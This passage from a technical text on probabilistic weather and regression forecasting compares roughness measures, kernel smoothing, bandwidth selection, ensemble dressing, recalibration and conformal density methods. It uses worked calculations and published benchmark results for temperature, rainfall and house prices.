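| Fisher information | ∫ f′(x)² / f(x) dx | °C⁻² | 1 | 41 | 0.99 |
| Total variation | ∫ \|f′(x)\| dx | °C⁻¹ | 0.80 | 5.2 | 0.80 |
| Number of peaks | Count of local maxima | None | 1 | 43 | 2 |
| Critical bandwidth | Least smoothing that leaves one peak | °C | 0 | 0.24 | 3.4 |

The integrated squared second derivative measures how sharply the density bends. Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log density, and total variation adds up all the rises and falls. For a fine ripple of fixed depth, the three measures grow roughly with the fourth, second and first powers of the ripple's frequency, respectively. The second derivative measure is therefore the most sensitive to detail that may be too fine to matter. None of the three measures penalizes a genuine second peak.

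The three measures depend on a forecast's scale as well as its shape. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies temperature differences by 1.8 and divides the squared-second-derivative measure by 1.8⁵, or about 19. That measure is also about 19 times as large for tomorrow's normal forecast as for the five-day one, whose standard deviation is 1.8°C, although neither has any wiggles. Multiplying the three measures by σ⁵, σ² and σ respectively removes the effect of scale.

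Hanebeck (2023), in *Closed-Form Information-Theoretic Roughness Measures for Mixture Densities*, prefers Fisher information because the normal density has the lowest value for a given variance. After the correction for σ, the value is 1 for a normal density and higher for any other. The normal density does not minimize the second-derivative measure. A density proportional to (9 − x²)³ between −3 and 3 has a standard deviation of 1 and a value of 0.14, below the normal's 0.21. Hanebeck counts this against the measure, which is fair only if the normal density should count as the smoothest.

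The correction for σ also has a drawback. The two-peaked forecast has an overall standard deviation of 3.6°C, so its corrected Fisher information is 13, about a third of the rippled forecast's 41. For forecasts with separate peaks, correcting by the width of one peak works better than correcting by the overall spread.

The measures also differ for densities with jumps. For a histogram, the second-derivative measure and Fisher information are infinite, while total variation is finite and equals the sum of the sizes of all the jumps.

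A count of peaks should exclude those below a minimum height. Thirty of the rippled density's 43 peaks lie more than 4°C from the centre, where the density is below 0.0003. In *critband*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report an extreme case in which a standard R function found 772 peaks in a smoothed sample of 500 values. They blame too small a bandwidth, but that can't explain all the peaks, because a sum of 500 normal curves of equal width has at most 500. The rest are probably rounding errors where the density is almost zero.

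Bernard Silverman proposed the critical bandwidth in 1981. It is the smallest bandwidth at which the smoothed density has no more than a chosen number of peaks, here one. The definition works because, as *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016) explains, widening normal-shaped bumps never adds peaks to the smoothed density. *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* notes that this is not generally true of other shapes. Unlike a count of peaks, the critical bandwidth distinguishes fine wiggles from broad peaks. Smoothing by a quarter of a degree leaves the ripple with one peak, while merging the two cold-front peaks takes 3.4°C.

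For an ensemble, we must also check whether chance could have produced the extra peaks. Silverman's test smooths the sample until one peak is left, draws new samples from that curve, and counts how often their critical bandwidths are at least as large as the original sample's. According to *Multimode* (2018), Hall and York proved in 2001 that the test is not consistent, meaning that its error rate need not approach the stated level as the sample grows, and they proposed a correction. Stray clusters in the tails can also determine the result. The critical bandwidth is unstable when peaks barely separate. In ten simulated samples of 600 values, Zhang and Wang found that it varied by 26% of its mean, compared with less than 1% for two distant peaks.

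Another approach is to find the fewest peaks possible when the CDF may change by up to a stated amount. *Persistence Barcodes versus Kolmogorov Signatures* (2014) proves that the "taut string", the shortest curve that fits inside a band around the CDF, gives the fewest. A band of 3.2 percentage points around the rippled CDF contains the normal CDF, so one peak is enough for that band. The taut string's density is a series of flat steps, as *Densities, spectral densities and modality* points out, so a density with few peaks can still have many jumps.

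### Smoothing the forecast and scoring it again

These measures do not use the outcomes, so they cannot show whether the detail in a forecast is real. We can check this directly by smoothing the forecast by increasing amounts and calculating the mean log score at each bandwidth, using outcomes that were not used to build the forecast. For the rippled forecast, we can calculate the long-run result both when the ripple is false and when it is real.

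| Bandwidth | Log score if outcomes follow N(0,1) | Log score if outcomes follow the rippled density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.642 | 1.242 |
| 0.1°C | 1.485 | 1.277 |
| 0.25°C | 1.420 | 1.406 |
| 0.5°C | 1.431 | 1.431 |
| 1°C | 1.516 | 1.516 |

If the ripple is false, smoothing improves the score quickly until the ripple is gone, but if it is real, even light smoothing worsens the score. Beyond about 0.5°C the two columns match, because no ripple is left and further smoothing only widens the forecast.

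This widening can mislead, because it can improve the score even when there are no wiggles to remove. If a forecaster reports a smooth normal density with half the true standard deviation, smoothing it with a bandwidth of 0.87 restores the correct spread and improves the log score by 0.81. To guard against this, we can shrink each smoothed density towards its mean until it has its original standard deviation. With this correction, the score falls to 1.419 and stays there if the ripple is false, and rises to 1.419 if the ripple is real.

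Walz and colleagues choose their bandwidth by essentially this method, using the log score because it is much more sensitive to the bandwidth than the CRPS. They note that the method can fail when outcomes repeat exactly, because the log score rewards spikes on recurring values and the best bandwidth can then be zero. To prevent this, they remove each outcome's own value from the forecast before scoring it. If the best bandwidth still falls to zero on new data, they take this as a sign that the quantity is discrete and should not be smoothed. Rounding alone can have the same effect, and dequantization is then the better response.

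With an ensemble, the curve always starts with a very high penalty, because point masses give an infinite log score to almost any new outcome. The early fall in the penalty shows only that the forecast needed a density. It is more useful to compare the bandwidth in use with somewhat larger and smaller ones. *A note on kernel density estimators with optimal bandwidths* (2026) suggests, as an upper limit, the largest bandwidth that keeps the smoothed CDF inside the confidence band of the original empirical CDF. For fifty members, a 95% band extends about 0.19 above and below the empirical CDF, so this limit permits a lot of smoothing.

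### Why smoothness alone cannot rank forecasts

A measure of smoothness does not depend on the outcome, so the forecast that minimises it is the same whatever the forecaster believes. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 100°C has a Fisher information of 0.0001, one peak and almost no curvature, so it would score better on these measures than every useful forecast of tomorrow's temperature. Correcting for the standard deviation does not help, because all normal forecasts then score the same, including one centred on 40°C in January.

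Adding a smoothness penalty to a proper score generally makes it improper. Take the log score plus 0.1 times the Fisher information, and a forecaster who believes N(0,1). Among normal reports with mean 0, the expected penalty is

ln σ + 1/(2σ²) + 0.1/σ² + a constant,

which is smallest at σ² = 1.2. The forecaster does best by overstating the variance by a fifth. For a small penalty, moving slightly away from the honest report costs almost nothing in log score, while the gain in smoothness is proportional to the size of the move.

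Roughness penalties have a legitimate use in building a forecast. Fitting a density to data by the log score alone produces a spike at each data point, so in 1971 Good and Gaskins added a penalty for roughness. Madrid Padilla and Scott (2015) explain in *Nonparametric density estimation by histogram trend filtering* that one version of this penalty is proportional to Fisher information and amounts to a prior belief that smooth densities are more likely. The modeller may hold such a belief, and a judge can then score the forecast without any penalty.

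When data are scarce, the choice of penalty determines the shape of the fit. *Density estimation with non-parametric methods* describes a penalty on the log density that is zero only for normal curves, so making it very strong pulls the estimate towards the normal with the sample's mean and variance. Even with a penalty, the fit may contain false bumps. Madrid Padilla and Scott point out that Good and Gaskins's convergence proof covers only the probabilities of intervals, so it does not rule out bumps that become small and numerous as the data grow.

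### Smoothness across cases and over time

All these measures describe how a single density changes along the temperature scale. People also call forecasts smooth when they change gradually from one case to the next, but this is an independent property. Three successive forecasts for Saturday might be normal curves centred on 8°C, 11°C and 7°C, so that each density is smooth but the sequence is erratic. A staircase forecast built from the same fifty past Saturdays is very rough but stays the same from day to day.

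EasyUQ also separates how distributions change between forecasts from how smooth each one is. It requires the whole distribution to shift upwards, or at least not downwards, as the single-number forecast rises, so the CDFs for different days never cross, but each CDF is still a step function. Smoothing along the temperature scale will not prevent erratic updates, and averaging successive forecasts may not remove spikes that they share.

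### A short procedure

1. Count repeated outcomes. Säilynoja and colleagues suspect a discrete component when one exact value makes up more than 2% of the sample.
2. Plot the forecast's own density on plain and logarithmic axes, with several neighbouring cases on the same plot.
3. Draw the PIT histogram with about five bins, and again with twenty if there are many hundreds of outcomes.
4. Calculate the Fisher information (or the total variation, if the density has jumps) and the critical bandwidth, and state the units.
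5. Smooth the forecasts by increasing amounts, keep their standard deviations fixed, and plot the held-out log score against the bandwidth with error bars for the differences.
6. Smooth if the score clearly improves, and keep the detail if it clearly gets worse. If the differences are within their error bars, a shallower version of the detail is a reasonable compromise.

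## Smoothing a forecast: calculations and simulations

Smoothing removes false peaks from a forecast but also widens it. We can calculate both effects exactly for simple examples, and the results suggest how to choose a method and how much to smooth.

### Why smoothing widens a forecast

Kernel smoothing with normal bumps gives the distribution of X + hU, where X follows the original forecast, h is the bandwidth and U is an independent draw from N(0,1). The variances of independent quantities add, so

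variance after smoothing = variance before smoothing + h².

In *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?*, Jewson (2003) derives the same formula for an ensemble, starting from the variance of its members.

Suppose the truth is N(0,1) and the forecaster already reports it. Smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.5 turns the report into N(0,1.25), and the log score gap is

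½ ln 1.25 + 1/2.5 − ½ = 0.012.

The PIT histogram becomes slightly humped. The lowest and highest tenths each hold 7.6% of the values, the two middle tenths hold about 11% each, and the 90% intervals contain 93.4% of the outcomes. For small bandwidths the gap in expected score is about h⁴/4, so halving the bandwidth cuts it to roughly a sixteenth, and light smoothing of a good forecast has almost no effect on its expected score.

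If the forecast has the false ripple 1 + 0.8 cos(10y), smoothing with bandwidth h reduces the ripple's depth from 0.8 to 0.8 · exp(−50h²/(1 + h²)). We can therefore split the log score penalty from the last section into two parts, one for the remaining ripple and one for the added width.

| Bandwidth | Depth of ripple | Gap from ripple | Gap from widening | Total log score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
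| 0 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.1°C | 0.49 | 0.066 | 0.00002 | 0.066 |
| 0.2°C | 0.12 | 0.0034 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 0.25°C | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 0.5°C | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.2°C removes 98% of the penalty. The best bandwidth is about 0.25°C, but any bandwidth from 0.2°C to 0.5°C is far better than no smoothing.

Smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.5°C cuts the log score gap to about a twentieth but doubles the CRPS gap. The ripple worsens the CRPS by only 0.0009, while the extra width from smoothing worsens it by 0.0019. Any bandwidth above about 0.4°C gives a worse CRPS than leaving the ripple in place.

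In the last section, we removed the extra width by shrinking the smoothed forecast towards its mean. We can also shrink the forecast before smoothing it. If the original forecast has standard deviation s, multiplying every distance from the mean by √(1 − h²/s²) keeps the final variance at s². For s = 1 and h = 0.5, the factor is 0.87.

### How much to smooth an ensemble

An ensemble needs more smoothing than a rippled density because its point masses fall at random. If an ensemble has fifty members drawn independently from the true distribution, N(0,1), we can average the score gaps over all possible ensembles.

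| Bandwidth | CRPS gap | Quadratic gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0113 | Infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.0102 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 0.0093 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | 0.0084 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0088 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.0246 | 0.023 |

Both scores are best at a bandwidth between 0.4 and 0.5, and Silverman's rule of thumb gives 0.41. But smoothing improves the CRPS by at most 0.003, compared with a best attainable score of 0.564, so a forecaster who looked only at the CRPS would have little reason to smooth.

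A forecaster who uses the same bandwidth every day will smooth some days too little. Jewson fitted one bandwidth to a year of 51-member ensemble forecasts for London Heathrow. At ten days ahead, the density had several peaks on the day with the widest ensemble but not on the day with the narrowest. Jewson warns that the peaks don't reflect a real feature of that day's forecast. The fitted bandwidth was a compromise over the whole year, and it was too small to merge the members when the ensemble was widest.

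### Fitting a formula instead

A forecaster can avoid choosing a bandwidth by fitting a named distribution to the members. Whether this works better depends on the true density. The table gives the average quadratic gap for fifty independent members when the true density is N(0,1) and when it is the cold-front density, which has two peaks 7°C apart, each with a standard deviation of 1°C. In the middle column, the bandwidth comes from a common version of Silverman's rule, 1.06 standard deviations divided by the fifth root of the number of members.

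| True density | Fitted normal curve | Kernel smoothing, rule of thumb | Kernel smoothing, bandwidth 0.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Two peaks | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.010 |

If the true density is normal, the fitted curve has about half the error of the smoothed ensemble, because only two numbers have to be estimated from the data. The fitted curve has eight times the error of the better kernel estimate when the true density has two peaks, because it is highest midway between them, where the true density is almost zero. The rule of thumb also does badly in this case, because it sets the bandwidth from the overall spread, which comes mostly from the distance between the peaks. The resulting bandwidth of 1.76°C doubles the width of each peak. More flexible formulas, such as the skewed families that economists use, can reduce the error of the fitted curve without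 a bandwidth, but only for the shapes they can represent.

Another option is to penalise roughness while fitting. A penalty on Fisher information also widens the forecast, as we calculated in the last section. With a weight of 0.125, it adds as much variance to N(0,1) as a bandwidth of 0.5. A penalty that is zero for every normal curve avoids this when the truth is normal, but a strong penalty of this kind would merge the two cold-front peaks into one.

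### Dressing an imperfect ensemble

These calculations assume that the members come from the true distribution, but the members of real ensembles rarely do. Meteorologists call replacing each member with a bump "dressing" the ensemble, and they usually choose the bumps using past forecasts and outcomes. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining Dynamical and Statistical Ensembles*, warn against basing the width of each bump on the past errors of single forecasts. Those errors include the uncertainty about the starting conditions, which the spread of the ensemble already represents, so the dressed forecast would count that uncertainty twice.

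Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, propose a method that can narrow the ensemble as well as widen it. With d members x₁ to x_d, the density is the average of d normal bumps, each with standard deviation σ, centred at

a·xᵢ + ω.

The forecast mean is a times the ensemble mean, plus ω, and the forecast variance is σ² + a² times the ensemble variance. Standard dressing fixes a at 1, so it can only add variance, which makes an ensemble that is already too wide worse. In Bröcker and Smith's version, ω depends on the ensemble mean and σ on the ensemble variance, and a numerical search fits all the parameters together by minimising the mean log score over past forecasts.

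For temperatures at Heathrow five days ahead, the fitted relation was

forecast variance = 1.93 + 0.53 × ensemble variance.

A simpler method, without the extra terms in ω and σ, gave a forecast variance of 0.17 + 1.0 × ensemble variance. It uses a single scaling factor for both the mean and the spread, so it could not correct the spread without distorting the mean. Both methods have an average variance of about 3.9. But when the ensemble variance is 1, the more flexible method gives 2.5 and the simpler one 1.2, and when it is 8, they give 6.2 and 8.2 respectively. The more flexible method had the better log score, which suggests that the ensemble's spread carried information about the uncertainty but changed more from day to day than the uncertainty did.

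If a few outcomes fall far outside the ensemble, fitting the bandwidth by log score may produce a very large bandwidth that covers them but blurs the forecast on every other day. Bröcker and Smith deal with this by mixing the dressed ensemble with the long-run distribution for the time of year, so that the bandwidth only has to fit the ordinary days. In ten-day forecasts for Heligoland, a German island in the North Sea, the long-run distribution received a weight of 5.1%. The mixed density is therefore always at least 5.1% of the long-run density, and its log score can be at most −ln 0.051, or 2.98, worse than that of the long-run forecast.

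Bröcker and Smith also tested the methods on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, using fifty-member ensembles started from noisy observations. Standard dressing did about as well as their own method, probably because these ensembles already had the right spread. At longer lead times, when the ensembles were clearly not normal, both methods beat a fitted normal curve. A method therefore benefits most from rescaling the ensemble when the spread is wrong, and from representing other shapes when the true distribution is far from normal.

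### Recalibrating without destroying the density

Dressing builds a density from ensemble members, but a forecaster who already has a density may only want to correct its calibration. *Calibrating probabilistic forecasts from an NWP ensemble* (Nipen and Stull, 2011) describes an earlier weather method that adjusts an existing distribution to be calibrated in the long run. The general method is to collect the PIT values of past forecasts, estimate their CDF, φ, and replace the forecast F with φ(F). If only 3% of past outcomes fell below the 10% quantiles of their forecasts, the new forecast gives a 3% probability to outcomes below the original 10% quantile.

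By the chain rule, the density becomes

new density = φ′(F(y)) · f(y).

Any irregularity in the slope of φ therefore carries over into the forecast. The simplest estimate of φ is a step function that rises by 1/N at each of N past PIT values. Its slope is zero between the steps and infinite at them, so it turns even a smooth forecast into point masses.

Joining the past PIT values with straight lines restores a density, but a very noisy one. Between two neighbouring PIT values, the slope is 1/(N + 1) divided by the distance between them. These distances are random, and many are several times smaller or larger than average. If the original forecast was correct, recalibrating this way worsens the expected log score by an amount that approaches 1 − γ ≈ 0.42 as N grows, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. More calibration cases do not help, because the distances shrink but vary just as much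 relative to their average. The method therefore improves the log score only if the original miscalibration worsens it by more than 0.42. It would improve a normal forecast with half the true standard deviation, which worsens the score by 0.81, but not one with twice the true standard deviation, which worsens it by only 0.32 and would become worse still after recalibration. By contrast, the CRPS of a correct N(0,1) forecast gets worse by about 0.56/N, or 0.0006 with 1,000 cases.

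Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, found the same problem in practice. They trained neural networks to predict mixtures of three normal curves on 57 datasets, then recalibrated the forecasts using 15% of each dataset. The straight-line map significantly worsened the log score. They proposed a smooth map that replaces each step of the staircase with an S-shaped curve. It improved calibration without a large increase in the log score.

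The smooth map works because each part of its slope averages over many past cases. With the smoothing that Dheur and Ben Taieb used and 1,000 calibration cases, we calculate that recalibrating a correct forecast worsens its log score by about 0.025, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. About two thirds of the 0.025 arises because the S-shaped curves extend beyond the 0-to-1 scale, so the map loses a little probability in both tails. A forecaster who cares about extremes should correct for this loss.

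Dheur and Ben Taieb also prove that recalibration with a step function is a conformal method if each step has height 1/(N + 1) instead of 1/N. This explains why it calibrates so well, and it means that recovering a density is the same problem for this recalibration as for other conformal methods.

### Densities from conformal forecasts

Tudor and colleagues build their basic forecast by adding each of N held-out errors to a single predicted value. This gives N possible outcomes, each with probability 1/(N + 1). The remaining probability, 1/(N + 1), lies at plus and minus infinity, so they move it to the lowest and highest of the N values. They prove that the CDF of the PIT values then differs from the uniform CDF by at most 1/(N + 1), provided the order of the cases carries no information.

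They propose two ways of getting a density from the resulting staircase. One, called quantile matching, keeps only the values at K evenly spaced probability levels and calculates the density from the gaps between them. This loosens the guarantee, allowing a PIT error of up to 1/K + 1/(N + 1). With 100 quantiles and 1,000 held-out cases, that limit is 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

Using fewer quantiles gives a steadier density because each gap between neighbouring quantiles spans more cases. The distance between two neighbouring cases varies randomly by about 100% of its average. With 1,000 cases and 100 quantiles, each gap spans ten cases, so its length varies by only about 32%.

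The other method is kernel smoothing. Tudor and colleagues choose the largest bandwidth at which the smoothed CDF stays within a set tolerance of the staircase, measured at the middle of every step, whereas most bandwidth rules try to minimise the error of the density. Their rule limits the damage to calibration, because moving the CDF by at most ε changes the PIT values by at most ε. Their kernel is shaped like an upside-down parabola, for which the best bandwidth has an exact solution. The two methods can be combined by applying kernel smoothing to the 100 quantiles.

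The test data are the logarithms of the simulated house prices from the first section. The simulation combines a general price trend, separate trends for regions and house types, neighbourhood effects and the features of each house. The true distribution of each log price is normal. A machine-learning model was trained on 715,111 sales, and the held-out errors come from up to 275,043 others. The table gives the integrated squared error of the density for 1,000 held-out cases, as before, and for two larger sets.

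| Method | 1,000 held-out cases | 10,000 | 275,043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full staircase, kernel smoothing | 3.440 | Not computed | Not computed |
| Full staircase, direct differences | 0.474 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| 100 quantiles, direct differences | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| 100 quantiles, kernel smoothing | 0.179 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

With 1,000 cases, quantile matching cut the error by more than 60%, but with 275,043 cases the advantage almost disappeared. Every method then had an error of about 0.17, which probably has little to do with roughness. The method gives every house the same error distribution, shifted to its predicted price, so it can't correct a poor prediction or adapt to houses whose prices are harder to predict.

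The improvement with more data is larger than simple differences between neighbouring cases would allow, because those differences stay equally noisy however many cases there are. The computation presumably took differences over a coarser grid, so the full staircase with direct differences probably had some smoothing already.

Kernel smoothing of the full staircase does very poorly because of the bandwidth rule. Tudor and colleagues plot results for tolerances of 0.001 and 0.01. With 1,000 cases, each step of the staircase is about 0.001 high. The tolerance applies at every step, so the place where the cases are most unevenly spaced determines the bandwidth for the whole curve. By our rough calculation, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a bandwidth that reaches only about one neighbouring case on each side, which leaves a row of spikes. An error of 3.44 is consistent with a bandwidth that narrow.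 With Silverman's rule, random noise and widening together would add less than 0.01 to the error for a normal curve of about this width. The tolerance rule worsens the density to protect calibration, which was never in much danger.

Quantile matching made the same rule workable, because the 100 quantiles are already much more regular than the 1,000 cases. Smoothing the quantiles did not reduce the density error any further, but it lowered the Dawid-Sebastiani score, a proper penalty that uses only the forecast's mean and variance. With 1,000 cases, the score was −2.32 for the smoothed quantiles and −0.58 for direct differences, probably because direct differences leave no density beyond the outermost quantiles and so make the variance too small. About 2% of outcomes should fall in those empty tails, where the log score is infinite. Direct differences therefore can't be used with the log score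 until someone adds tails, even though they had the lowest density error.

### Distributions from simulation draws

Bayesian forecasters face a similar choice. Their models usually have no formula for the final predictive distribution, so they draw thousands of parameter values by computer simulation and, for each one, often draw an outcome too. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compare four ways to turn these draws into a distribution:

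- the staircase CDF of the simulated outcomes,
- a kernel-smoothed density of the simulated outcomes,
- a normal curve with the mean and variance of the simulated outcomes, and
- the average of the model's own densities, one for each draw of the parameters.

The last method, called the mixture of parameters, needs no bandwidth. If each parameter draw specifies a normal curve, the method averages those curves. Kernel smoothing instead uses one outcome drawn from each curve, which discards the curve's shape, and then approximates that shape with a bump of arbitrary width. Averaging the curves avoids both steps and adds no artificial variance.

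Krüger and colleagues ask whether each method is consistent, meaning that the score gap between the approximation and the model's exact predictive distribution shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows. For the CRPS, the staircase and the mixture of parameters are consistent whenever the exact distribution has a finite mean, while the normal curve is consistent only if that distribution is normal. The staircase cannot be used with the log score. For this score, the consistency proofs for the mixture of parameters and for kernel smoothing require the outcome to lie in a bounded range, and those for kernel smoothing need further conditions that are hard to check in practice.

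Krüger and colleagues ran a simulation with a known target, a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve with slightly heavier tails. They repeated it 1,000 times, using draws that depend on each other, as they do in real applications. The mixture of parameters needed only 50 draws under the log score, and 150 under the CRPS, to do better than kernel smoothing with 20,000. Kernel smoothing's log score gap varied a lot between repetitions, even in large samples.

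The tails explain much of this instability. Beyond the furthest draw, a kernel density falls as fast as the tail of a single narrow kernel. For example, if the furthest of 1,000 draws from a standard t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom is at 3.8 and the rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of 0.29, an outcome of 5 is about four bandwidths beyond that draw.

| Forecast | Log score at an outcome of 5 |
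|---|---|
| True t density | 8.6 |
| Normal curve with the same variance | 11.7 |
| Kernel density | 15.3 |

An outcome at least this far from zero occurs only about once in 5,000 forecasts, but the kernel density's penalty depends heavily on where the last draw fell. If that draw had been at 4.5, the penalty would have been about 8. Two runs of the same model can therefore get noticeably different log scores for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Krüger and colleagues found that kernel scores from small samples varied substantially among sixteen runs of one model of US economic growth.

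Their results also show that smoothing does not always improve the CRPS. In the growth forecasts, the plain staircase had a better CRPS than the kernel density, whereas in our table for fifty members, smoothing lowered the CRPS gap. The number of draws explains the difference. For independent draws from N(0,1), the rule of thumb changes the CRPS gap as follows.

| Number of draws | Staircase | Kernel smoothing, rule of thumb |
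|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0113 | 0.0087 |
| 1,000 | 0.00056 | 0.00060 |
| 20,000 | 0.000028 | 0.000040 |

With many draws, the empirical CDF is already very accurate, and smoothing adds more error by widening the distribution than it removes. The rule-of-thumb bandwidth is designed for estimating the density, which requires a larger bandwidth than estimating the CDF.

A forecaster who will use only the CDF can therefore leave the staircase unsmoothed. Toccaceli (2026) does this deliberately in *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression*. The method sorts past cases by a single predictor, divides them into the groups that give the best CRPS, and forecasts with the staircase of past outcomes in the relevant group. It is designed to produce prediction intervals, which do not need a density.

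### What a simulated truth can settle

Simulations can measure the error of a density directly, which is impossible with real records because they contain only one outcome for each forecast distribution. Simulations can also separate sampling noise from other causes of error. In the house-price simulation, for example, the results with 275,043 cases show how much error would remain with almost no sampling noise.

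Whoever designs a simulation chooses how smooth the true density is. Tudor and colleagues used normal distributions and Krüger and colleagues used a t distribution, so in both studies any bump in an estimated density was an error. Methods that smooth more were bound to look good, as long as they did not widen the forecast too much. Real house prices might favour a different method, because buyers and sellers often agree on round figures. In our comparison of a fitted normal curve with kernel smoothing, changing the true density from one peak to two reversed the ranking.

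Records of real outcomes can show whether a particular kind of detail improves forecasts, but they may not show why it doesn't. When Jewson replaced the normal curve with a kernel density in the Heathrow forecasts, the likelihood hardly changed. It was impossible to tell from the data whether the temperature errors were close to normal, or whether they were not and the ensemble failed to predict the departures from normal. The smooth normal curve was an adequate forecast in both cases, but it would describe the weather well only in the first.

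## Comparisons on weather records and benchmark datasets

We can judge smooth or rough forecasts on recorded data only by their scores and calibration. The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same forecast before and after smoothing, because nothing else changes. Comparisons between different methods are more common but harder to interpret, since they usually differ in much more than smoothness.

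### Turning a single number into a staircase

Isotonic distributional regression, which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting published in 2021, builds predictive distributions from past forecasts and outcomes. It assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, meaning that the probability of an outcome at or below any given threshold does not rise as the forecast rises. EasyUQ is the version for single-number forecasts.

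Suppose we have five past days and want the probability of a temperature at or below 8°C.

| Forecast | 6°C | 7°C | 8°C | 9°C | 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 5.5°C | 8.2°C | 7.1°C | 8.6°C | 10.4°C |
| 1 if the outcome was at or below 8°C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted probability | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The third row should never rise from left to right, but it does between the forecasts of 7°C and 8°C. The method therefore pools those two days and assigns each the average of their values, ½. Repeating this for every threshold gives a complete CDF for each forecast. The distribution for a forecast of 7°C or 8°C has probability ½ at 7.1°C and ½ at 8.2°C. More past days make the steps in the CDF smaller, but the distribution always consists of point masses at past outcomes. For a forecast between two past ones, the method interpolates between their CDFs.

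Walz and colleagues explain that the method's distributions have the lowest mean CRPS on the past data of any set that respects the ordering, and that the same holds for a wide class of other proper scores. The distributions are also threshold calibrated on the past data, though neither property holds exactly on new days. The method has no tuning parameters. The assumed ordering can be slightly wrong. For example, the CDFs of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, which breaks the assumption. If the standard deviations are similar, though, the crossing is far out in a tail and does little harm.

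### Choosing the bandwidth

Smooth EasyUQ applies the same kernel smoothing to every forecast, which preserves the ordering of the CDFs. Walz and colleagues choose the kernel's shape, which determines the tails of the forecast, as well as its bandwidth. The candidate shapes are Student t curves, from a very heavy-tailed one with 2 degrees of freedom to the normal curve.

The usual way to choose a bandwidth is to leave out each past day in turn, refit the method and score the forecast for the missing day. At a grid point with 5,114 past outcomes, that means 5,114 fits. Walz and colleagues fit the method only once, then remove each day's own outcome value from its forecast and rescale the remaining weights. They choose the bandwidth that minimises the mean log score of these forecasts, because the log score is more sensitive to the bandwidth than the CRPS is.

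When a temperature occurs on many days, leaving out only one day's share of the probability at that value would not stop the bandwidth h from shrinking to zero. At the Polish grid point from earlier, each distinct temperature occurs about 67 times on average, so nearly all of that probability would remain. As h shrank, the density at the value would grow like 1/h, and the log penalty would fall.

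Outcomes that occur only once are penalized more as the bandwidth h shrinks. With a normal bump, this penalty grows like 1/h², so even a small share of such outcomes keeps the bandwidth from collapsing to zero. With a t-shaped bump with ν degrees of freedom, the penalty grows only like ν ln(1/h). By our calculation, the best bandwidth then falls to zero whenever fewer than one outcome in ν + 1 is unique, which for ν = 2 means fewer than a third. Heavy-tailed bumps therefore make this collapse more likely, although they protect a forecaster against unexpected outcomes in the tails.

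### Smoothing temperature forecasts

Walz and colleagues tested both versions on forecasts of air temperature roughly 1.5 km above sea level, at 2,048 grid points around the world. They fitted the method separately at each point to data from 2010 to 2016 and scored it on 2017 and 2018, which gave nearly three million forecasts. The single-number forecasts came from long-run weekly averages, a neural network, and HRES, a physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The table gives the mean CRPS, in degrees, for forecasts three days ahead, including those from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble.

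| Forecast | CRPS before smoothing | CRPS after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| EasyUQ on long-run averages | 2.038 | 2.043 |
| EasyUQ on the neural network | 1.671 | 1.667 |
| EasyUQ on HRES | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.696 | 0.685 |

Smoothing changed the CRPS of the EasyUQ forecasts by at most 0.005, and not always for the better. This fits the earlier calculations for large numbers of simulated draws, since EasyUQ uses thousands of past outcomes. The bandwidths were not tiny. For HRES, the most common choice was a Student's t kernel with 10 degrees of freedom and a median bandwidth of 0.49°C.

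The ensemble's CRPS improved by 0.011. An ideal ensemble of this size with a similar CRPS would gain less than 0.004 from the best bandwidth, so most of the improvement probably came from the added width, which helps because raw ensembles are often too narrow.

The log score can compare only the smoothed versions. Among forecasts based on HRES, a normal curve of fixed width scored 1.694, Smooth EasyUQ 1.640 and a smoothed conformal forecast 1.627. Smooth EasyUQ gave the outcomes about 5.5% more density than the normal curve did, in geometric mean. The conformal forecast scored slightly better than Smooth EasyUQ even though its shape is almost the same every day and only shifts with HRES, so a flexible shape brings little benefit for temperature.

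### Smoothing rainfall forecasts

Daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport gave a different result. Many days are dry, and EasyUQ reproduces this without any adjustment because it puts probability only on past outcomes. Smoothing spreads the point mass at zero in both directions, so the forecast gives some probability to negative rainfall and too much to light drizzle. Walz and colleagues also tried moving all the probability on negative amounts to zero. The table gives the mean CRPS in millimetres for 2015 and 2016.

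| Days ahead | EasyUQ | Smooth EasyUQ | Smooth EasyUQ, negative amounts moved to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 1.001 | 1.033 | 1.016 |

Smoothing made the one-day CRPS almost 4% worse, a much larger effect than in the temperature forecasts. If a correct forecast gives probability p to a dry day, replacing the point mass at zero with a normal bump of bandwidth h alone adds about 0.234p²h to the expected CRPS. With a 60% chance of a dry day, a bandwidth of a third of a millimetre would add 0.028, which is as large as the whole observed increase.

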